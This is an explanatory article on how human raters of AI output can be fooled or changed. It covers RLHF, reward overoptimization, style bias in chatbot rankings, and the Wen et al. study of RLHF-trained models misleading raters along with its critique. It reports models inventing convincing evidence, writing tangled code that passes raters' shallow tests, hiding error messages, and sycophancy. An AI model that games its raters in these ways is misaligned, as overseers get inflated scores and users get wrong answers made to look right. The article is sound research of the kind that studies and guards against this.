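# Human raters as scorers of AI output: how they can be fooled and how they can be changed

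## Human judgment as a score, between model judges and measured outcomes

Human raters score the outputs of AI systems, such as chatbot answers, summaries, computer programs and clips of robots at work. Developers use the scores to pick the better of two outputs, to rank competing systems and to train new ones. An output can fool a rater into approving something wrong, and a long run of outputs can change a rater, who then scores the same answer differently than before. How much either problem matters depends on what developers do with the scores and what other sources could supply them.

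### The scoring loop

A scorer rates a system's outputs, and the ratings determine which outputs are kept or how the system changes. The scorer can be a person, another model, or a measured result such as a program passing its tests. In the simplest case, best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the system. Training uses the ratings to change the system itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this with ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely and responses like the poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Each is a stand-in for true quality, meaning how good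 the output is by the standard the score was meant to track.

A stand-in measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target, which is the popular version of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms: selecting high scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score, the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds at extreme scores, the optimizer's own actions disturb that relationship, and other agents game the measure. In a toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a system writes one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4.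 The score mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature and comes out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it would pass a spot check. Keeping the highest-scoring of four draws raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, but keeping the highest-scoring of a hundred lowers it to 0.47, because most batches that large include the rare bad output, which has the highest score.

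### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of putting human raters into the training loop. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that it could work on a small budget. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and the agent learned from ratings on under 1 percent of its behavior. With language models the steps are these:

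1. The developer samples prompts, and the model writes two or more responses to each.
2. Raters say which response they prefer.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts those preferences. The common Bradley–Terry form gives each response a number r and puts the probability that a rater prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).
4. The language model writes new responses in bulk, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward the high scorers.

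A reward model stands in for human raters because step 4 uses far more responses than people could rate in real time, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. The same paper cites a 2022 result that explains why developers train on human feedback. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

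*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines three separate reward functions. True quality is what the developer wants, and establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit. The human rating is one person's judgment under a time limit. The reward model's score predicts that rating, and it is the only one of the three that training raises directly. A high score can therefore fail to reflect true quality either because the reward model mispredicts the rater or because the rater is wrong.

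The best-known measurements concern misprediction. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the "gold" score from the large model peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed d(α − βd), with α and β fitted to each reward model. That curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

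Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of rating data. In their model, the attainable gain grows like the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fit that form closely. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the attainable gain requires raising that number to roughly its fourth power.

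Both teams used a model in place of human raters, so their curves describe how a reward model departs from its raters. Collecting more comparisons narrows that gap but doesn't correct the raters' own mistakes. If a rater is swayed by rhetoric, a reward model that imitates that rater perfectly will reward rhetoric too.

### Annotators and users

The people in step 2 may be annotators or users. Annotators are paid to score outputs under instructions. Wen and colleagues, for example, hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them self-described teachers, writers, editors or students. These annotators had three minutes to decide which answer to a question about a long passage was right. User feedback comes from the people the system serves. On ChatbotArena, a public site, visitors type their own prompts, read responses from two models and pick one. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and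 thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI added feedback from these buttons as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update, but withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

A user knows what they wanted, while an annotator has to guess from the prompt. But what one user wanted may not be useful to anyone else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections that people typed during ordinary conversations. A model classified only 47.9 percent of these as applying to every user with the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, that feedback doesn't apply to everyone who wants a pasta recipe. Users also return to the system their ratings helped shape, so they have more exposure to it than an annotator who works through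 one batch.

### Three scorers compared

Besides human raters, developers can use model judges or measured outcomes to score AI output. A model judge is a reward model, or a general language model prompted to grade. A measured outcome is a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether code passes its tests, a response matches a known answer, or a game ends in a win.

| | Model judge | Human rater | Measured outcome |
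|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be wrong in ways an output can exploit? | Yes: length, option order, stray punctuation | Yes: confidence, flattery, length | Yes, wherever the measure and the goal differ |
| Can the output alter it? | Not until developers retrain it | Yes | Only by tampering with the test or its surroundings |
| How soon does it learn the truth? | Never, unless developers supply it | Often after scoring, sometimes never | The result is the score, though it may take time to arrive |
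| What does each score cost? | Little for a reward model, more for a judge that writes long critiques | Minutes of paid time | Almost nothing for a program; much more for a slow real-world result |

Measured outcomes are the strongest of the three where they exist, but they can still be exploited. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent trained on the game's points found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It circled there and scored about 20 percent above human players without finishing the race. Still, an output cannot raise a measured score by being persuasive. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a checking program returns the same number every time, immediately and nearly free. But the task has to be checkable, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards*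 (2026) lists proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment as areas without an exact checker. In such areas, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), developers are moving to language models that grade against weighted rubrics.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that model judges have rewarded responses consisting only of punctuation. It also reports that errors carry over between judges from different model families, so a second judge is a weaker check than it seems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* observes that the strongest judges repeatedly write long critiques and use a large share of the resources for each training step.

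Model judges also accept more wrong answers when an explanation is attached. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation. The judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers with no explanation and 29.7 percent with an ordinary justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments did not lower the rate further. Rejections of correct answers also fell by about 11 points, so on average the judges had become more willing to accept any answer but were about as able as before to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two of the newer proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not show the drop in rejections on the main dataset, though Luna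 did on another. No people judged the same items, so the study can't show whether they would have done better.

There is better evidence that people have information model judges lack. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. A strong model judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It preferred that revision in 34 percent of the large model's cases and 54 percent of the small model's, apparently because it gave too much weight to style.

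I would not lean on the exact figures for real conversations.

A model decided which revisions counted as fixed, and on that data it agreed only weakly with a human checker (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The result is more reliable for answers that the researchers had corrupted on purpose, where agreement was 0.81. On those answers, the judge picked the large model's fixed revision 54.6 percent of the time. The human annotators also found it very hard to compare such long responses in pairs. The user who ran into the problem seems to have more of an advantage than people in general.

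Experience with a system can also help a person notice problems that automated evaluations miss. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, while the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because users in a small trial had liked it.

Unlike a model judge, a person can experience the result of an output, but they usually rate the output before that happens. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an online shopping study with 200 people, half of whom used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings simulated by another model. This half asked the chatbot about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service at 3.74 out of 5 on average. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65.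 In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise blames too much focus on short-term feedback for the model's sycophancy and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Human scores are also expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgment on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. Aouad and colleagues collected 300,000 judgments from a model. The same number from people would cost between $450,000 and $900,000 at those rates and take up to 15,000 hours.

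The remaining difference is that outputs can change a human scorer. In the study by Cai and colleagues, explanations affected a model judge's verdict only while they were in its input, and the model was unchanged when it judged the next item. A person remembers earlier outputs, and those memories can affect later scores. Manheim and Garrabrant give the physical analogy of someone who places windmills using a model of wind speed and builds enough of them to slow the wind that the model described.

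### One example of each failure

Fooling a rater means raising an output's score without improving its quality or changing the rater's standards. In a clear example recounted by Dharna and colleagues, people in an early human-feedback experiment watched a screen and judged whether a robot claw had grasped an object. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters' idea of grasping had not changed, but they could not see depth. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

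Changing a rater means altering them so that they would now score the same output differently. The game of Go offers a mild case. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, that went against what players learn from childhood. Some thought the operator had made a mistake. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the work, says that players now find the move reasonable and that top players have adopted corner patterns from a later version of the program. A teacher who would have marked the move wrong in 2015 might praise it today. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, not anyone's approval. Players could test the new ideas by whether they won games, but someone rating a chatbot's advice seldom has such a clear test.

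## What counts as fooling a rater

Fooling a rater raises an output's score without raising its quality, and leaves the rater's standards and beliefs about the task unchanged. A fooled rater usually has a false belief about the output, such as that the robot claw is holding the object, but would drop that belief if they saw the scene from the side.

### Approval can rise while accuracy stands still

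Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Raters accept 90 percent of the correct answers (540) and 30 percent of the wrong ones (120), so the approval rate is 66 percent, and 82 percent of the accepted answers are correct. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing and changes nothing else, so raters accept 60 percent of them (240). The approval rate rises to 78 percent even though the system is right as often as before, and only 69 percent of the accepted answers are correct.

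Approval would also have reached 78 percent if the system had really improved, from 60 to 80 percent correct:

| | Before training | Wrong answers become more convincing | More answers become correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Correct answers that raters accept | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Approval rate | 66% | 78% | 78% |
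| Accepted answers that are correct | 82% | 69% | 92% |

A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell the last two columns apart. To do that, the developer has to check raters against outputs whose correctness is known from another source and measure what share of the wrong ones they accept (the false positive rate).

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) puts the same point in terms of odds. The paper is about AI-generated results in science, but its formula is general. The odds that an accepted output is correct equal the odds before anyone judged it, multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct outputs to the rate for wrong ones. In the example, the starting odds are 1.5 to 1. Before training, the ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, which gives odds of 4.5 to 1. After training, it is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which gives 2.25 to 1. If raters came to accept 90 percent of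 wrong answers too, the ratio would be 1, and their approval would carry no information about whether an answer was correct.

Kamitani and Shirakawa also observe that people already accept most genuine work, so the ratio changes mainly with how much false work they accept. In the example, getting every answer right would raise approval to 90 percent, while making every wrong answer convincing would raise it to 94 percent with accuracy still at 60 percent.

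### Noise, reward model errors and lies

Raters make many mistakes that no output can exploit. Someone who clicks the wrong button one time in ten does so for good and bad answers alike, however the answers are written. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this kind of error. Raters sometimes pick the worse output, but enough comparisons still recover the quality of each one, up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can hold even when the rater's view of events is noisy, provided that the view has no other flaw and the rater reasons correctly about what they see.

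Noise can still inflate a score for a while. If a developer has a hundred answers rated once each and keeps the highest-scoring ones, some will have scored well by luck. A second round of ratings removes that luck, but not an error caused by the output itself, because the next rater will tend to make the same error.

Exploiting a reward model's errors is different from fooling a rater, and showing the output to a person is a simple way to tell them apart. Wen and colleagues cite a summarization system that other researchers had trained to maximize ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable. Anyone who read one would have rejected it, so the system exploited the measure without fooling people. Wen and colleagues regard such failures as less harmful because people can spot them, and as easier to produce because training raises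 the reward model's score directly. A trick learned against the reward model doesn't necessarily fool people, but it may well do so because the reward model learned its preferences from human ratings.

Fooling a rater also doesn't require a lie. If a system guesses at a hundred answers and the developer keeps the one raters like best, that answer will fairly often be a convincing mistake, even though nothing in the system aimed to convince anyone. Lang and colleagues adopt a similar definition of deception from the philosophical literature, under which a system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs while pursuing some goal other than truth, whether or not it intends to. Other researchers do require intention. When Wen and colleagues call misleading behavior "unintended", they mean that the developers did not set out to produce it, and are not describing the model's motives. A deliberate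 lie that the rater catches does not count as fooling, because it gains nothing.

### What the rater cannot see

The claw example comes from the early work on RLHF by Christiano and colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices between clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A backflip is easy to judge on a screen. Grasping is harder to judge, because a gripper between the camera and an object can look nearly the same as one closed around the object. The researchers added thick white lines as depth cues, which gave the raters the missing information without changing their standard. This is the natural fix when the problem is what raters can see.

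Lang and colleagues turned this kind of case into a theory. Let G be the true value of everything a system did during a run. The rater sees only part of the run, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the run by the value they expect under that belief. Call this apparent value G_obs. If the training method assumes that the rater saw everything, then it learns G_obs in place of G, and with unlimited data the best-scoring system is the one whose runs look best. The rater overestimates a run when G_obs is larger than G and underestimates it when G_obs is smaller. From these two errors Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference system:

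- *Deceptive inflation*: the average overestimation goes up, and so does the apparent value.
- *Overjustification*: the average underestimation goes down, but so does the true value.

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training on appearances fails to produce the truly best system, as long as what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened. A system's apparent value minus its true value equals the rater's average overestimation minus average underestimation. The system trained on appearances has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best system, so this difference is larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

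Both failures appear in two toy examples in which an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. In the first, the agent can add a command that discards error messages. When the second package is missing from the log, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. A rater who seldom suspects hiding will reward an agent that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second example, a successful installation produces no message by default. A rater who suspects that no message means the agent skipped the job will reward an agent that prints a long log, even though the rater would prefer not to read one. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a PhD student spending an entire weekly one-hour meeting on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps. Experiments with simulated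 raters matched the predicted switching points between behaviors exactly in the first example, and in all but four settings in the second.

Telling raters to be more suspicious therefore doesn't solve the problem in general, because raters who are too suspicious reward needless display, just as raters who trust too much reward answers with hidden errors.

Overjustification is a borderline case of "fooling" in the ordinary sense. It fits the definition because the score rises while the quality falls, but the rater believes nothing false about the long log. Their mistake is that they would have given too low a score to the quiet run they might have seen instead.

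The theory assumes a rater with no memory, who reads the hundredth log the same way as the first. A real rater who once discovered a hidden error would read the next log that shows no errors differently, so this assumption limits the theory to how raters are fooled and excludes how they change. The theory also assumes that the rater doesn't know how the system behaves. A perfect reasoner who did know would judge correctly on average, which would remove the gap between apparent and true value.

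Lang and colleagues tested whether training could account for the rater's limited view by supplying the exact beliefs of a simulated rater. In three of the four versions of their examples, the corrected method found the best behavior where the standard one had failed. Knowing these beliefs was not enough in the fourth version, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors along the way. How much the rater minds the suppression therefore cannot be inferred from their choices. Outside a simulation, the rater's exact beliefs would not be available either.

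### Length, formatting and confidence

A rater can also see the whole output and still judge it by the wrong features. It is quicker to notice length, bold type, bullet points and a confident tone than to tell whether an answer is right. The largest record of how much these surface features count comes from public rankings by human vote. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72 percent of 999 decisive votes. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits votes on Chatbot Arena encourage, on a scale where structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16. Factual correctness scored 0.11, about the same as confident statements at 0.10, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found a similar pattern in numerical ratings. Length had the strongest association of any feature, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation,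 although the accompanying survey of what people value had no question about it. Disclaimers and refusals were associated with ratings about 2 points lower.

Some of these correlations are surely justified, since a longer answer may be more complete and a disclaimer may be useless padding. Confidence is the most worrying cue because a system can easily sound certain when it doesn't know the answer.

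In August 2024 the people who run Chatbot Arena tried to separate style from content in its ratings. The site already computed these with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a single strength. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang expanded the model to include differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. The expanded model estimates a coefficient for each style feature and adjusts each chatbot's strength for those features. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading chatbots, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

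The dispute over Llama 4 showed what a developer could gain by tuning for votes. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, one of its vice-presidents, quoted by Willison (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on the site, by then called LMArena. The score put that version in second place, but the model people could download was a different one. The Decoder (2025) described the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. LMArena then tested the standard version, which came in 32nd. In Meta's defense, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the company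 had labeled the model experimental and that the rules did not expressly forbid customized versions.

Later that month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* from LMArena (now Arena) extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. The experimental Llama and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. In the same analysis, very enthusiastic answers had beaten neutral ones 64 percent of the time.

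Whether a surface cue fools a rater depends on what the score is supposed to measure, so whoever collects the score has to say what that is. This vote had no standard of correctness behind it. If the ranking was meant to record enjoyment, nothing went wrong, because a visitor who enjoys a long, cheerful answer has received what they wanted. If it was meant to record ability, second place was badly misleading. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the released version as 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index built from many capability tests. The fall of thirty places suggests how far tuning for votes can move a rank, but the two versions may have differed in more than style.

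Arena has since tightened its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer who wants a model listed before release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version the public will get, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it differs. Developers may still test several anonymous variants privately. The main text ranking now corrects for style by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site returned its ranking of search systems to uncorrected scores, because style affected those votes differently. The following month it began filtering out users who seemed to vote arbitrarily, which removes noise but doesn't correct for careful voters who prefer bold type.

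If style mostly fools voters, correcting for it should bring a ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) checked this in *What Wins a Vote?*, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. After they accounted for which model wrote each answer and the other features they measured, a one-standard-deviation difference was associated with 11 percent higher odds of winning for bold text, 17 percent for variety of vocabulary, and 8 percent for length. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more.

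But correcting the rankings did not make them agree better with the tests. The correlation with Epoch AI's index was 0.72 before correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after correcting for everything. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though none of those differences was statistically clear. One explanation is that better models also format their answers better, so the correction removes some real quality along with the bias. Another is that the benchmarks cover too few of the models whose rankings changed most, some of which were missing from the comparison. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies the presentation and holds the content fixed could settle the question. Until someone runs one on these sites, the votes show that style matters to people but not how often it leads them to prefer a worse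 answer.

### Too little time

Lack of time makes the other two problems worse. A rater who stops at page three will miss an error in plain view on page nine, just as if they had never received that page. Lang and colleagues therefore mention hurried evaluators alongside those who see only part of what happened.

The study by Wen and colleagues shows how far raters' checks can fall short. In the reading task, raters had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which most adults would need about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, they had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, while the benchmark's own test sets contain 34 tests on average. A program that handles simple inputs but fails on unusual ones will therefore pass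 most human inspections, a weakness the researchers went on to examine in their training experiment.

People who can't check everything rely on shortcuts. Wen and colleagues list earlier findings that raters approve flawed answers when these are assertive, flattering or verbose, so time pressure probably gives surface cues more weight. The French votes are weak evidence for this. Bold text was associated with 15.8 percent higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1 percent higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. The figure for varied vocabulary, which a person notices only by reading, changed little (16.2 against 13.7 percent). The evidence is weak because people decide for themselves whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or habits. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how carefully anyone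 read.

The remedy depends on whether the rater lacked time, information or skill. With another fifteen minutes, a rater could have read the passage, but more time with the same video of the claw would have shown them nothing new. On some tasks, a rater with all the information and plenty of time would still make mistakes because they lack the skill.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a system gives a wrong answer with an entirely honest explanation of the steps that led to it, including the mistaken one, and the rater accepts the answer. Fooling needs no intent, so even an honest explanation fools the rater if it raises the chance of acceptance. If the rater would have accepted the answer without any explanation, that is an ordinary mistake. In the example at the start, raters accepted 30 percent of wrong answers before training. If explanations of this sort raise that to 60 percent, they fool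 raters. They could also help raters. An explanation that makes the faulty step easy to find might lower acceptance to 20 percent.

A single wrong argument can both fool a rater and change their beliefs about the task. A persuasive explanation might fool a rater into accepting a bad statistical method in one answer. If the rater then uses that method to mark the next ten answers, those scores reflect the changed beliefs.

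Suppose a rater accepts a correct answer because it is long and has neat headings. The definition still covers this case if the headings raised the score without improving the answer. It is this strict because training makes outputs like the approved one more likely, headings included, whether or not the rater approved it for a good reason. The same preference will also raise the score of the next wrong answer with neat headings.

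When a presentation makes raters more likely to accept a correct answer, researchers can test whether it fools them by presenting a wrong answer the same way. If acceptance of the wrong answer rises about as much, the presentation fools raters, and their correct verdict was partly luck. If acceptance rises only for correct answers, the presentation helps raters recognize them. A line-by-line proof can do this because any proof of a false claim has at least one invalid step.

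The answer at the end of the proof is no more correct than the same answer on its own, so a developer who counts only correctness as quality would have to say that the layout raised the score without raising the quality. Most developers would rather count being easy to check as part of quality, up to the point where checking takes the rater more effort than it is worth. The long installation log is past that point. It proves that the job got done, but the rater would have been better off with the job done and no log.

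## Whether training on human approval makes models misleading

A wrong answer that a rater accepts earns the same reward as a correct one, so training on approval could make a system's mistakes more convincing. In the main experiment on this question, Wen and colleagues trained models on stand-ins for human approval and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. People accepted far more of the wrong outputs from after the training. But another team later reviewed the code and found that the models had been trained without information that any model would need to answer correctly.

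### Two tasks with an answer key

The researchers needed tasks with known right answers so they could count the mistakes that raters accepted. For reading, they used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and kept only the correct option and the most popular wrong one for each question. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

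They started from two open models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and first trained them to imitate worked examples. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. For reading, a task-specific reward model learned to imitate the verdicts that people in an earlier study had given, without a time limit, on answers and their arguments. A general reward model learned from about 38,700 votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, no large enough set of human verdicts existed, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because raters in the pilot had relied on a few simple tests. Its correlation with people's later verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between the people themselves and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

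Thirty-five readers, who could see the passage, and ten engineering and computer science students made the final judgments under the time limits described earlier. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 students, but after a trial round they dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, worked carelessly or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts. The people who stayed were therefore probably harder to fool than ordinary annotators. They judged answers to 250 questions per dataset without knowing which version of the model had written each output, and nobody judged the same question twice. Each person rated their confidence that the output was correct from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 25, and any rating above 50 counted as approval.

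### More approval without more accuracy

Training raised approval in all three settings and barely changed how often the model was right:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

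After the model's task-specific training, readers who could see the passage misjudged its answers more than half the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. Part of the reason is that "unsure" counted as a rejection even when the answer was right.

The first two rows also allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs and how much to correct ones. Accepting another wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while accepting another correct one raises approval but lowers errors. If accuracy stayed constant, wrong outputs therefore gained half the sum of the two changes, and correct outputs gained half the difference (approval minus errors). In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the new approval went to wrong programs. This is close to what would happen if mistakes became more convincing and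 nothing else changed. With the general reward, wrong answers gained 8.4 points and correct ones 1.0. With the task-specific reward, wrong answers gained 10.8 points while correct answers lost 4.8.

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setting, so an increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible or lazy raters accounted for the result. In the reading task, error rates rose for 71 percent of raters with the task-specific reward and 76 percent with the general reward. In programming, they rose for 90 percent, but this figure is the least certain because it comes from only ten people (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading result). Readers used the full three minutes on both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's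 programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

### How the wrong outputs got through

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, while the trained version's were more convincing. When asked about the effect of redirecting funds toward open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong option with what looked like quotations from the passage, including an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. The rater found the statistics convincing. In other cases it picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer, which can mislead even a rater who looks them up. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the untrained model, which sometimes exposed its mistake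 by starting out defending one option and ending up defending the other.

In one programming example, the model wrote a faulty program both before and after training. The earlier program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests and the later one only 26.8 percent, yet the rater caught the error in the first and approved the second. The first program had a clearly separated function where the error was easy to find. The second was a tangle of nested loops, so the rater gave up on reading it and wrote simple tests instead, all of which the program passed. Training had rewarded programs for passing similar tests. Across the wrong programs, training led to fewer helper functions, more complicated control flow, and fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

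Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with the answer key as the reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Accuracy went up, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. On the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing because the reward did not encourage good ones, and raters tended to say they were unsure. The researchers conclude that the flaws in the original rewards had led the models to exploit human weaknesses. The comparison does show that training with this code doesn't always mislead people to the same degree. But besides being free of human bias, the answer key differs from the reward models by containing information about the story in the reading task, and that information turned out to matter a great deal.

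### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The original team's published starting model already chose B for 88.5 percent of questions. These results made the three researchers suspicious, so they checked the code and found two faults in the reading task.

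The first fault concerned the model being trained. The code cut each passage to fit a 482-token limit, about a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The second fault concerned the reward models, which received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. An appendix to the original paper lists the training inputs without a passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the consequences. For most questions, the model had to guess, and the reward model could not tell whether the guess was correct.

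To see how much this mattered, they reran the reading task with the general reward. With the original setup, the reward again rose during training while accuracy slipped. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the reward. In a third run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

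The third run doesn't quite fit their summary, in which they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. Restoring the stories explains why accuracy climbed to 72 percent, but either the newer model or the new prompts must explain why accuracy stopped falling even without the stories. They did not test these two changes separately. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they were on an academic budget.

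A more important limit is that no people judged the new outputs. Chandna and colleagues looked for reward hacking by checking whether reward rose while accuracy fell, but a model can become better at misleading people without showing that pattern. At 72 percent accuracy, 28 percent of the answers are still wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those a reader with three minutes would accept. The rerun shows that this kind of training can make a model much more accurate when the information is available, but not whether the remaining mistakes become more convincing.

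The programming task had similar but milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read. The critics didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore more credible than the reading results. It has a different weakness as evidence about human approval, because the reward came from two easy tests and no person's opinion entered the training directly.

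### The reply

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team says the limited information was part of the design, since real raters can't check a long article for every answer and judges in earlier experiments had also worked without the whole story. It adds that popular training software routinely cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The team also stands by the word "unintended", because nobody instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. On this view, the study built a "model organism", a system given a known flaw so that researchers can see what the flaw causes.

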